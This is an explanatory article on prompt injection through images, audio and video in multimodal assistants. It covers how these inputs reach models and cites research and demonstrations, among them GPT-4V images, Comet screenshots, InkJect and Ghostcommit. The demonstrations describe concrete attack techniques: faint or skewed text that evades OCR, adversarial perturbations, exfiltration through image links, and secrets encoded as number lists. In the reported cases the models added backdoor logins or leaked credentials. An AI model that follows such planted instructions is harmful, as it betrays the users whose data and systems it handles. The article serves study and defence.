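# Prompt injection through images, audio and video in multimodal assistants

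## How assistants take in images, sound and video

A multimodal assistant is a product built on a language model that accepts images, audio or video as well as text. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each accept some combination of these. A user can give the assistant a photographed receipt, a recorded meeting or a link to a lecture and ask about it. Much of this material comes from other people, who may have put instructions in it.

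Prompt injection means placing instructions in material an AI system processes so that the system follows them instead of, or as well as, its user's. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content in a single prompt and then trust the response as if the two were firmly separated. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls the material the system reads but not what the user asks. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text asking for approval.

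Text in an image can also act as an instruction to the model. Willison (2023), in *Multi-modal prompt injection image attacks against GPT-4V*, reports a harmless example from the autumn when OpenAI began letting users upload images to GPT-4. Meet Patel uploaded a white image containing a line of black text and asked for a description. The text was an instruction to stop describing the image and give a greeting, and GPT-4 replied with the greeting. In a demonstration like this, one person can be both the attacker and the user. It becomes an indirect injection when the user got the image from somewhere else and never noticed the text.

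A jailbreak is an input by which the user makes a model break its own safety rules, so the user is the attacker. Willison (2024) complained that people keep calling jailbreaks prompt injection, and researchers still use the terms inconsistently. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes jailbreaks as a form of *direct* prompt injection, in which the attacker controls the whole input. The distinction matters for defence because, as Chen and colleagues point out, a hijacked response can comply with every safety policy and still do harm. For example, a filter for dangerous content is unlikely to block an email that lists somebody's appointments.

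### From an uploaded picture to the language model

Claude does not receive an image's metadata, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, and OpenAI states that its models do not process metadata or original file names. An instruction in an image file therefore has to be in the pixels to reach these models.

The service next shrinks any image that exceeds the model's limits. Claude processes images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch counts as one token, the unit in which a language model handles its input (for text, a word or part of one). An image of width $w$ and height $h$ uses $\lceil w/28 \rceil \times \lceil h/28 \rceil$ tokens, which for the screenshot is 69 × 39 = 2,691. Claude models from version 4.7 onwards accept up to 4,784 tokens and a long side of 2,576 pixels, so they receive the screenshot at full size. Earlier models accept up to 1,568 tokens and a long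 side of 1,568 pixels, so they receive a copy of 1,456 by 819 pixels, the largest that fits with the same proportions. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the service then pads the right and bottom edges to a multiple of 28 (for the smaller copy, 21 empty rows at the bottom), and the model receives the padded image.

Other companies set different limits. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels. By default, its GPT-6 Astra keeps an image at its original size unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and the service rejects any image that needs more than 30,000 patches. Developers can choose a cheaper setting that shrinks the image to at most 2,500 patches. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image on GPT-5.6, which shrinks from 35,344 patches to 2,500. That leaves about one pixel in fourteen. Google's *Media resolution*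 lists a default of about 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4.

The user sees the original image, but the model may receive a much smaller copy. An attacker can prepare an image whose text appears only in that copy. Whether the image is shrunk depends on the model, the setting and the image's size. It can also depend on the application, since Anthropic advises developers to resize images themselves before uploading.

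After the cutting and scaling, the encoder, a part of the model, turns the image or sound into the numbers the language model works on. The companies' guides cover token counts but not this step. In vision-language models (language models that take images and text as input) whose designs are public, a neural network usually turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the patch and its surroundings. A smaller network then converts that vector into the format the language model uses for words. The converted vectors go into the prompt before or after the user's question.

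The model usually reads a street sign in an image with the same machinery it uses to recognise a dog, with no separate step to extract the text. Documents can be an exception. At several settings, Gemini receives both an image of each PDF page and the text stored in the file. An attacker can therefore attack in two different ways. Readable-text injection is an instruction written as text inside an image or video frame, whether plain, faint or distorted. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image or sound, computed by optimisation, that makes a model produce an output the attacker chose. It doesn't need any text, because changing the pixels changes the vectors, which are all the language model receives from the image.

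### Sound, by way of a transcript or directly

Older voice assistants convert sound to text. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, the language model answers the transcript, and a synthesiser reads the answer aloud. Chen and colleagues note that this chain loses acoustic information and adds delay. It also limits attackers, since a sound can influence the language model only if the recogniser produces words from it.

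An audio-language model takes in sound directly, without first transcribing it. Chen and colleagues classify these models by how they combine sound with text. In the continuous-feature design, an encoder extracts acoustic features from the recording and an adapter projects them into the same space as word vectors, much like image patches. Nine of the thirteen models they examined use this design.

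Three others use discrete tokens. Here the model holds a codebook, a fixed list of reference vectors $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and replaces the acoustic feature $e_t$ at each moment $t$ with the number of the nearest entry:

$$z_t = \arg\min_k \lVert e_t - c_k \rVert_2$$

Those numbers then serve as extra words in the language model's vocabulary. SpeechGPT has only 1,000 of them, while GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio have more than 16,300. The lookup works like rounding, so two slightly different sounds can end up with the same code, which erases the difference between them. This makes it harder to compute an adversarial perturbation, because the standard method has to trace how a tiny change in the sound changes the output, and it can't do that through the rounding step. Kimi-Audio, the last of the thirteen, feeds the language model both the codes and the continuous features.

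According to Google's documentation, its service merges a recording's channels into one and downsamples the audio before Gemini processes it. Each second of audio uses 32 tokens, though Google's page on media resolution gives the figure as 25. Gemini also responds to sounds other than speech, such as birdsong and sirens.

With sound, unlike with most images, the user's instructions can arrive in the same form as the material they refer to. When a user types a request to summarise a recording, the recording is clearly content to summarise, not instructions to follow. In a voice chat, the instructions are also spoken, sometimes in the same audio stream as the material, and the model has to work out which voice is the user's.

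### Video as frames and a soundtrack

Assistants process video as a series of images plus sound. By default, Google samples one frame per second, adds the soundtrack as a single channel, and inserts a timestamp every second. On Gemini 3 and 4, each frame gets 70 tokens, a sixteenth of what a still image gets, though a developer can raise this to 280 for footage with dense text. These defaults limit an attacker, because small writing that the model could read in a photograph may be lost in a video, and something on screen for less than a second can fall between two sampled frames.

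tbreak (2026) reported that Google announced "agentic" video understanding on 1 September 2026. In this newer mode, the model moves around the timeline and loads frames, sound or transcript as the question requires. An outsider who plants an instruction forty minutes into a lecture can no longer count on the model loading that part. But if the model fetches the transcript, it receives anything spoken in that stretch as ordinary text.

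### Why orders and material end up in one sequence

The language model receives the company's rules, the developer's instructions, the user's question, the photo and whatever the assistant has fetched from the web as a single sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. David C contrasts this with databases, where attackers long got commands executed by typing them into web forms. Parameterised queries solve that problem by guaranteeing that the database engine never interprets what a visitor typed as an instruction. He argues that language models have no equivalent because underneath they make no distinction between data and instructions, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

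Companies use special tags to divide the row into roles such as system, user and tool (for material the assistant fetched), and training is supposed to make the model respect them. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, quotes a rule from the first version that explicitly covers pictures and sound. Under that rule, instructions inside multimodal data, file attachments and tool outputs count as information, not orders.

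Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how far role tags determine the role a model assigns to text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the role from the model's internal state. Because the text was the same every time, the probes could only learn the effect of the tag. The researchers then put a whole short conversation about gardening inside user tags. The probes still scored passages in the style of the model's private reasoning as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text, so the style outweighed the tag. In 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most.

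Those experiments used text, so they do not settle how a model treats words inside a picture, but there is some reason to expect it to do no better. Anthropic's sample code for developers puts the image and the question in one message whose role is "user". Even if the model tracked the tags perfectly, they would give a stranger's photo the same standing as the user's own request. Only the model's learned habit of treating the contents of pictures as information would keep it from following instructions in the photo.

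### The parties, and what the attacker knows

Chen and colleagues study audio, but their threat model (a statement of who attacks whom, and by what means) also fits images and video. It involves a user, an assistant, and an outsider who can tamper with the material but can neither see nor change what the user asks. The user unknowingly delivers the attack by uploading a clip from the internet or by letting the assistant join a meeting where one participant's audio contains an attack as well as speech. Sometimes an agent, an assistant that carries out tasks on its own, fetches the media itself. Google's interface accepts the address of any public YouTube video, so anyone who can publish one can supply input.

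The attacker's job is harder when they don't know what the user will ask, because the same image has to work whether the user wants a description, a translation or a joke. The user's presence also constrains the attacker, at least in attacks that depend on going unnoticed.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. White-box attackers know its weights, the numbers set during training, and can calculate exactly how each pixel or sound sample affects the output. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and read outputs. Chen and colleagues defend assuming white-box access even for commercial products, because many providers publish their audio models or release close relatives of them. Against a closed model, the attacker has to hope for transfer, meaning that an attack built on one model also works on another. Attacks that use readable text need neither white-box access nor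 transfer, since anyone can type a sentence onto a picture.

How much an attacker can gain depends largely on tool calls, the actions a model triggers in other software, such as sending an email or reading a file. David C's rule of thumb is that an attack can do as much damage as the attacker could do with direct access to those tools. Chen and colleagues gave their test assistants tools for web search, file download, calendar listing and email. The calendar and email tools together are enough to send a stranger the user's appointments.

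### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the system did what the attacker wanted, as the study defines it. A success under this definition may be harmless. Patel's greeting harmed nobody, but it counts as a success if the attacker's aim is to displace the user's request. In the same post, Willison describes a more serious attack by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher. Rehberger used text in a picture to instruct GPT-4 to summarise the private conversation so far and put the summary into the web address of an image on his server. The model complied, the chat window requested the image from that address, and the summary was recorded in the server's log.

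Rehberger's leak required two failures. The model had to follow the text in the picture, and the chat window then had to load an image from an outside server. If the chat window had blocked the image, the model would still have followed the text, but no data would have leaked. A test that checks only the model's output would count both cases as successful attacks.

Chen and colleagues report two figures for this reason. One is the share of trials in which the target response appears word for word in the output. The other is the share in which the intended behaviour follows. For most behaviours three other language models judge this second figure, and it can fall below the first: two of the audio models tended to utter a planted falsehood and then correct it in later replies. For tool calls it is a product,

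$$P_i \times P_s \times P_e,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of trials with a call, $P_s$ the share of those calls with correct syntax, and $P_e$ the share of the well-formed calls that run with the right name and arguments. If each of the three were 90%, the attack as a whole would succeed 73% of the time.

Ye and colleagues tested an agent that summarises a web page on a computer holding a file of secrets. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. An ordinary planted command succeeded in 26% of attempts on one model and in 0 to 2% on the others. When they added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the success rate rose to between 56 and 70% on every model. The models and the task were the same in both cases, so each rate applies only to one kind of message against one system and does not measure how safe a model is in general.

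Low success rates also need careful interpretation, because many attackers can try again. If an image succeeds in 2% of trials and the trials are independent, a hundred attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). The real chance may be lower, since an image that fails once on a given model may well keep failing. But an attacker who posts the image where thousands of assistants will read it does not need it to work often.

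## How these inputs differ from text as a route for attack

*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) found that models followed the same instructions more often as text than in non-text form. Security researchers, however, have mostly treated pictures and sound as an extra weakness, for reasons that are all partly true. An attacker can hide things in them from the user, adjust them in tiny steps, and get them past filters that only inspect text. A voice assistant also can't protect itself by ignoring speech.

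### What the user can notice

An image encoder processes every patch of a photograph, including writing barely brighter than the wall behind it, which a person looking at the whole picture may miss. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Image-based Prompt Injection* that image attacks are distinctive because the instruction must escape people's notice and still be legible to the model. These two aims conflict. When the researchers shrank the type for eight wordings that GPT-4-turbo had followed at least 90% of the time in large, bright letters, the success rate fell to 38% at three-tenths of the original scale and to zero at one-tenth.

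Attackers can hide ordinary text too. The CV in David C's example contained hidden text, and a web page can contain white type on a white background or characters that take up no space on the screen. The model still receives the words in full. But hidden text is easier to defend against, because a program can list every character in a text file and delete the invisible ones, and there is no equivalent list for a photograph.

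People often ask for a summary of a recording or a long report because they don't want to listen to it or read it. When nobody checks the original, an attacker doesn't need to hide the instruction, whatever form it takes.

### Tiny steps and plain words

Text consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker who wants to change a sentence slightly has to swap one whole token for another. Each of a pixel's three colour values can move by one step in 256 without anybody noticing, and an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has three million such values. Sound recorded at 16,000 samples per second gives an attacker that many values to adjust in every second. An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate which way to move each value.

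*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) describes an attack of this type. The user supplies a question $x_p$ and an image $x_v$. The attacker leaves the question unchanged and replaces the image with $x_v + \Delta_v$, choosing the perturbation $\Delta_v$ so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

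This advantage matters less than it seems, because plain words often work. Nagaraja and colleagues printed twelve differently worded instructions on photographs in visible letters, and GPT-4-turbo followed them in 73 to 100% of trials. Those rates are probably inflated, since the researchers sent each picture without a question that could compete with the printed instruction. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025) included a question, asking models what a picture of a tiger showed. All the models recognised the planted text, but only the larger ones, such as Llava-72B, Qwen-VL-Max and GPT-4, followed it correctly, so the more capable models were better targets for this attack.

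Attackers can also optimise text, though in coarser steps. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find short suffixes that made an attack message more effective. They also had a language-model agent propose, test and refine whole messages. Both methods need only black-box access.

### What happens on the way to the model

Shrinking an image, sampling a video or downsampling a recording can reveal an instruction that the user never saw, or destroy one. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, turned documents into page images at several sizes and planted a command to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels raised the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, by more than 25 percentage points, as did enlarging the type from size 20 to size 32. Using coarse pages as a defence would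 also make the model worse at answering the user's questions, on which it scored 42.2 at the coarsest setting and 48.7 at the default.

Products also process text, for example when they extract it from a web page or a scan, and this can make an attack stronger. Liu and colleagues converted page images to text with optical character recognition (OCR) and gave Qwen the transcript. Qwen carried out commands to add a marker or change the format in 41.8% of cases, compared with 1.1% when it received the page images and 71.0% when it received the original text. A product that converts scans to text before the model reads them may therefore cause the model to follow a command that it would have ignored in an image.

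Images also differ from text in where a command ends up inside the model. In tests on 48 documents, Liu and colleagues stopped the rest of Qwen's prompt from attending to the positions that held the command. This blocked every attack in text, but with images the success rate only fell from 53% to 47% for one command and from 79% to 76% for another. The image attacks stopped only when the researchers blocked the whole page, because the encoder had already spread the command to other parts of it. A defence that finds and masks the offending words would probably have to do so in the pixels, before the encoder runs.

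### Filters built for text

A filter that searches text for suspicious wording can't find words in a picture unless something extracts them first. The natural fix is to run OCR and filter the transcript. *Beyond Text* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks, describes an early attempt at this. FigStep, a method that turns a harmful request into a picture of a list, had a 36% success rate on GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model with image input. A modified version designed to get past the model's OCR detector reached 70%. GPT-4V is several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. They still show that a filter can check text in images, and that an attacker can write text that the model understands but the filter misses.

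Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports that the security company DeepKeep found something similar with newer models, which could still read skewed text that defeated OCR-based scanning. The equivalent check for sound is to transcribe the audio and filter the transcript, which fails wherever the transcript differs from what the assistant's own encoder picks up. An adversarial perturbation contains no words for either check to find. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, add that training a separate detector for every kind of input is expensive.

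Filters are not very reliable on text either. Zhang and colleagues tried three on text attacks that their automated search had found. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded in 71 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. PromptLocate, which deletes suspicious passages, made almost no difference. DataSentinel, which blocks suspicious documents, only reduced the rate to between 59 and 70%. DataFilter, which rewrites documents to remove planted instructions, reduced it to between 13 and 32%.

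### The same instruction as text and as an image

Few published experiments deliver the same instruction both as text and through another type of input and compare the results. Zhang and colleagues began with 21 pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as to answer in French and to answer in German. They gave each model one instruction as text and the other as writing in an image. They varied which instruction was in the image and which came first, and repeated each combination five times, for 420 queries on each of six models. Every model followed the text more often than the image, twice as often for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 300 times as often for Kimi-K2.6. When given only one instruction, the models almost always followed it in either form, so they could read and act on the images.

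The researchers then tested attacks on ten models with seven fixed message templates. In one benchmark, DirectInject, a model reads a document containing a planted command to use a tool, and the attack succeeds if the model calls the tool, whatever details it fills in. GPT-5.4 mini called the tool in 75% of cases when the document was text and never when it was an image. The rate fell from 98% to 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 100% to 64% for Grok 4.3. No model had a higher rate with images than with text in DirectInject or in AgentDojo, an existing benchmark in which agents use tools for tasks such as banking and travel.

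Fixed templates can understate what a determined attacker can achieve. Zhang and colleagues therefore pooled the messages from their two automated searches with those from seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on the task. They replayed every message as text and as an image on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and counted a case as compromised if any message worked. Claude Haiku 4.5 was still compromised far more often through text (98% of cases) than through images (10%). For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rates were nearly equal, at 100% for text and 98% for images. Claude Opus 4.7 (14% and 12%) and GPT-5.5 (19% and 17%) resisted most attacks in either form.

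Liu and colleagues planted commands in 191 documents and asked six models questions about the documents, which they supplied as text or as page images. One command was to add a marker after the answer, another was to put the answer in a special format, and a third was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The system prompt told the models not to trust the document.

| Model | Add a marker: text / image | Change the format: text / image | Replace the answer: text / image |
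|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% / 5% | 72% / 11% | 99% / 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% / 0% | 72% / 0% | 30% / 1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 1% / 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% / 47% | 98% / 60% | 31% / 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 65% / 4% | 62% / 2% | 0% / 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65% / 1% | 89% / 7% | 4% / 0% |

Qwen's 78% shows why an average over commands can mislead. A test that used only markers would have rated the model nearly safe with images, although a third-party page could still overwrite most of its answers. The gap between text and images also shrank when Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of eight candidate commands worked. Qwen's gap fell from 37 points to 3 for added markers and disappeared for formatting. Gemini's gaps for these two commands closed similarly, but GPT-5-nano's did not.

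### Why models obey text more

GPT-5-nano could transcribe more than half of the marker and formatting commands in the images but carried out none of them, so difficulty reading the images is not the main explanation. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026) found that a model retrieved facts with perfect accuracy from both text and a picture of the same text, even with 24 facts in one image.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Developers do this almost entirely with text, while images appear in training as things to describe. The researchers tested four open models before and after tuning. For Qwen3.5-9B, tuning raised the attack success rate from 2% to 69% with text, but only from 0% to 5% with images. The increase was also larger for text in the other three models, though in two of them by less than five percentage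 points.

They also trained three models to follow harmless instructions written in images. Attack success with images then rose by 13 to 19 points, although the training data contained no attacks. The difference may therefore shrink as developers train assistants to operate computers from screenshots, which requires them to act on what is on the screen.

DeepKeep's chief technology officer, Yossi Altevet, claims the opposite about the company's InkJect attack, saying that models obeyed an instruction in an image after refusing it as text. Davison's report gives no success rates for either form, and it names GPT-5.4 Mini as vulnerable, though that model went from 75% to zero in Zhang and colleagues' fixed-template test. Both findings could still be right. Zhang and colleagues note that harmful requests often succeed as images after models have refused them as text, and they treat refusing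 and obeying as separate behaviours, both weaker for images. An instruction blatant enough to trigger a refusal as text might therefore work better as an image, but nobody can check this until DeepKeep publishes a comparison.

### Speech as command and as material

The evidence on speech is thinner. Zhang and colleagues repeated the DirectInject test with synthetic speech on two models. The attack success rate was 27.3% for text and 1.3% for speech with GPT-Audio-Mini, and 50.5% for text and 15.8% for speech with Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. *Transcribe, Then Reason* warns that garbled synthetic speech can create a false difference between text and speech, but that seems unlikely to explain much here, because the two models scored 95% and 100% on questions about the spoken documents when no attack was present.

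*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) tested contradictory information rather than planted commands and found a similar preference for text. When a recording and a text disagreed, Gemini wrongly followed the text in 16.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 23.2%. When the researchers replaced the recording with its transcript, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. There is even less evidence for video. Lu and colleagues planted the same instructions in images, video and audio, but they didn't test them as text.

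In Zhang and colleagues' test, the attack was spoken and the user's request was text. In a voice chat, both can arrive as audio. If a user types a question about an uploaded recording, a developer can tell the model never to follow instructions in the recording, and the user loses nothing. In a live conversation, the same rule would make the assistant useless because it would also block the user's spoken requests.

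Typed messages can also mix instructions with content, as when someone pastes in an email and asks for a reply. But a developer can put quotation marks or tags around pasted text, and live sound has no such marks. Images occasionally serve as both content and instructions too, for example when a user photographs a to-do list and asks the assistant to work through it. Liu and colleagues simulated this by having the user permit the commands on a page without repeating them. Gemini then carried out the commands every time, though it had mostly ignored them in the same images when the user prohibited following them.

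### What OpenAI's rules say

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* still treats instructions in images and audio only as information. It assigns both its lowest level of authority, "No Authority", along with quoted text and tool outputs. Developers and users can't override this rule, but they can delegate authority under it, for instance by asking the model in plain text to follow the instructions in a picture.

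Under OpenAI's rules, an image should be a worse route for an attacker than pasted text. By default, instructions carry authority only if they are in unquoted plain text in a system, developer or user message. If a user pastes an article without quotation marks, an instruction in it has the user's authority unless the model infers that someone else wrote it. OpenAI asks the model to make that inference, and to check with the user before doing anything with serious consequences if the user may not have noticed the instruction.

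The default fits voice chat poorly because, taken alone, it would also deny authority to the user's spoken request unless a text instruction delegated it. If a developer delegates authority to all the audio, everyone within range of the microphone gets it. To prevent this, the developer would have to delegate authority only to the user's voice, which assumes that the model can tell voices apart.

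OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced a suite of tests to measure how closely models follow it. Research on teaching models which instructions take priority has focused largely on text, according to *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026). Its method takes text examples of conflicting instructions and moves the user's message into an image, so that the model learns the same order of priority for text and images.

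The table compares the four inputs on the points that matter most to an attacker and a defender.

| Input | Who can notice the instruction | What access the attacker needs | Which checks apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Anyone who reads it, unless it is in white type or invisible characters | A place in material the assistant reads | Text filters; removal of invisible characters |
| Image | Anyone who looks closely, if the words are legible at full size; nobody, if they appear only after shrinking or the attack is a subtle perturbation | The same for readable text; for a perturbation, usually the weights of the model or a similar one | OCR followed by a text filter, which can miss distorted words and can't detect a perturbation |
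| Audio | Anyone who listens, if the speech is clear | A file the assistant will process, or a voice within range of the microphone; usually weights for a perturbation | Transcription followed by a text filter, which can miss sounds that the transcriber doesn't turn into words |
| Video | Anyone watching or listening at the right moment | A video the assistant will open, with the instruction in a sampled frame or the soundtrack; usually weights for a perturbation | OCR on frames and transcription of the soundtrack, provided the check covers the same frames as the model |

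## Demonstrations on released products: readable text in images and screenshots

The first demonstrations came from ChatGPT users, who posted screenshots and videos of the model following text in a picture instead of their request. Later demonstrations targeted web browsers and coding tools, where an assistant can do far more damage than in a chat window.

### GPT-4V, October 2023

Willison collected three demonstrations against GPT-4V on 14 October 2023. In the simplest, plainly legible text in Meet Patel's image made the model reply with a greeting instead of describing the image.

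Riley Goodside made an image that looked like an empty white square, uploaded it to GPT-4, and asked what it said. The square contained nearly invisible off-white text telling the model not to describe the text, to claim that it didn't know, and to mention a 10% discount at Sephora, a cosmetics chain. GPT-4 followed these instructions. A user suspicious of an image might well ask the assistant what it says, and in this case that check would have returned the attacker's answer. Nobody was deceived in this demonstration, since Goodside knew what his image contained.

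Daniel Feldman put a similar instruction on an image of a résumé. It told the model to ignore the rest of the page and recommend hiring the candidate. GPT-4V complied, according to The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image*, which adds that recruitment software relying only on GPT-4's image analysis could become useless. But Feldman said the attack didn't always work and depended on exactly where he placed the hidden words. He is the only demonstrator in either account to mention failures, though the others may have had them too, since people tend to post the attempt that worked.

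Johann Rehberger's image, which got GPT-4 to send a summary of a private conversation to his server, was a cartoon robot with two speech bubbles. The bubbles contained plainly visible instructions to print a message announcing that the injection had succeeded, then output the link that carried the summary, and write nothing else about the picture. A user would therefore have had a chance to notice the attack in both the picture and the reply, although the data might already have been sent by the time the reply appeared. The Decoder pointed out that an attacker could combine this leak with Goodside's faint lettering, but neither account describes anyone doing so.

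Rehberger told OpenAI in April 2023 that attackers could extract data through image links in the model's replies. Willison was surprised that this method still worked in October, because he had assumed OpenAI would block images from outside servers.

OpenAI had anticipated that text in images could be misused, but mainly by users trying to jailbreak the model. In its safety documentation for GPT-4V, the company acknowledged that searching the text of a prompt can't catch instructions placed in an image, and said it had reduced the risk in the launch version. The Decoder inferred from Goodside's result that OpenAI had not considered low-contrast text. A defence against jailbreaks would have been poorly suited to these images anyway, because mentioning a sale or recommending a candidate breaks no safety rule.

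### Faint text in browser screenshots, October 2025

An AI browser has a built-in assistant that can read pages and take actions such as opening sites or going through the user's email. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, lets users screenshot a web page and ask the assistant about it. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that a page's owner could use this feature to give the assistant commands. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

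Chaikin placed an image on a web page with instructions for the assistant to use its browser tools for the attacker's purposes. The instructions were in light blue letters on a yellow background, too faint for the user to notice. When a user took a screenshot of the page and asked a question about it, Comet extracted the text and passed it to its language model without separating it from the user's question. The letters could be seen in the full-size image on close inspection, unlike the text in the attack on Google's Gemini described in a later section, which appeared only when software shrank the image.

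In this demonstration, the user, not the attacker, created the image by taking a screenshot, so a warning about files from strangers would not have helped. The screenshot still contained a stranger's words, which the assistant received together with the user's question.

Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet read the words with OCR, but they could not confirm it because Comet's source code isn't public. If they were right, Comet had turned an image injection into a text injection. That could have made the attack much stronger, since Liu and colleagues found that Qwen obeyed many more planted commands in an OCR transcript than in the page image it came from. It would also have been easier for Perplexity to filter the transcript than the image.

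The potential harm comes from the assistant's access to every site where the user is logged in. A browser's same-origin policy normally prevents a script on one website from reading the user's data on another, but it doesn't stop an assistant that acts with the user's own access from carrying information between them. Chaikin and Sahib warn that a comment on Reddit could therefore lead to actions in a bank account, an email inbox or a company's internal systems. They base this warning on the permissions that AI browsers have, and do not report a theft from a real account.

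They found a different weakness in Fellou, another AI browser. Fellou somewhat resisted hidden instructions but trusted the visible text of web pages. A user only had to ask it to go to a site, and the browser sent the page's content to its language model, where the text could override what the user wanted. This attack used no image, but it shows that an attacker may not need to hide instructions, because a user who asks an assistant to open a page has no reason to read it first.

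Brave reported the Fellou problem on 20 August and the Comet problem to Perplexity on 1 October. The next day it told Perplexity that it would publish, and it did so on 21 October. The post includes no replies from either company and doesn't show whether either had fixed its browser by then. Opera asked Brave to hold back another vulnerability, in its Neon browser, and Brave published it later.

Chaikin and Sahib advise companies to keep an assistant's browsing separate from ordinary browsing, and to let it open sites or read email only when the user explicitly asks. Requiring an explicit request would do little against the screenshot attack, since the user had called up the assistant deliberately. Separate browsing could help more, because an assistant working in a window without the user's logins could still follow the faint text but couldn't get into the user's bank account or inbox.

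Brave had a commercial interest in the result, and ends the post by promising its own users a safer version of the same kind of assistant. That is no reason to think the demonstration was false, and the description is detailed enough for others to try the attack. But Brave doesn't report how many attempts the attack needed, and a competitor has little incentive to publish failed ones.

### InkJect, July 2026

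The 2023 images and the Comet screenshot reached the assistant because the user did something with a picture, but in InkJect the assistant fetched the picture itself. The security company DeepKeep announced InkJect in a press release on 1 July 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect* (2026).

The attacker puts an image containing hidden instructions in a public code repository. When a developer asks an AI model to build a feature and refers it to that repository, the model opens the image and reads the instructions. DeepKeep hid them in white text on a white background, much as Goodside had done almost three years earlier, and also in skewed lettering that OCR failed to read.

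Davison describes one test in which a developer asked for a basic information page on a website. The hidden instructions made the model add a member login system with administrator credentials that would let the attacker into the site. DeepKeep says nothing indicated to the developer that the model had gone beyond the request. This presumably refers to the model's reply, because a login system needs a lot of code, and a developer who read all the changes would probably have noticed it. The attack works best on people who use an AI model to avoid reading the code.

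DeepKeep named Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.2 as susceptible. It reported the problem to both companies, and Davison mentions no response from either. The announcement says that success rates varied between the models but does not give the rates, so the list could include both a model that added the login system in most attempts and one that rarely did.

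DeepKeep sells protection for AI systems, and its chief technology officer used the announcement to argue that companies need purpose-built security. Like Brave, the company had reasons to present its strongest result. The announcement also doesn't say which coding tool was running the model, a detail that mattered a great deal in another experiment published ten days later.

### Ghostcommit, July 2026

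Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City disclosed Ghostcommit on 11 July 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. The attack steals a project's secrets in two stages that can be far apart in time.

The attack begins with a pull request, a proposal to change a software project, containing two harmless-looking files. One is an image, and the other is AGENTS.md, a text file that describes a project's conventions to AI coding agents. In AGENTS.md, the attacker instructs the agent to derive a constant, a fixed value used in the program, from the image. The image contains text instructions to open the project's .env file, which typically holds passwords and access keys, and convert its contents into a list of numbers.

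After the project accepts the pull request, nothing happens until a developer asks a coding agent for an ordinary feature. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the image and follows the instructions. It then writes the file's contents into the new code as a list of numbers, one per character, disguised as a technical setting. When the developer publishes the code, the attacker can convert the list back into the original file. In one run described in Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, the Cursor coding tool, using Claude Sonnet, produced a list of 311 numbers at the first attempt. The encoded text included access keys, database addresses and cloud credentials.

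The developer could have seen both the instructions, which were in an image anyone could open, and the stolen data, which was in the new code as a long list of numbers. But people who review code rarely look at the accompanying images, and the numbers looked dull and technical. Programs that scan code for leaked secrets missed the numbers too, because they look for strings that resemble passwords or keys. Automatic code reviewers had flagged the same theft when the instructions were plain text, but they missed the instructions in the image.

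The attack works only if a project accepts the attacker's files, a developer runs an agent where it can reach the secrets, and the resulting code ends up where the attacker can read it. To estimate how hard it would be to get the files accepted, the researchers examined 6,480 pull requests in 300 of the most active public repositories. Of the accepted pull requests, 73% had been merged without substantive review by a person or a program. An attacker's chances are probably lower than this suggests, because many of those pull requests may have come from regular contributors, and maintainers have more reason to check a stranger's changes to their coding agent's instructions.

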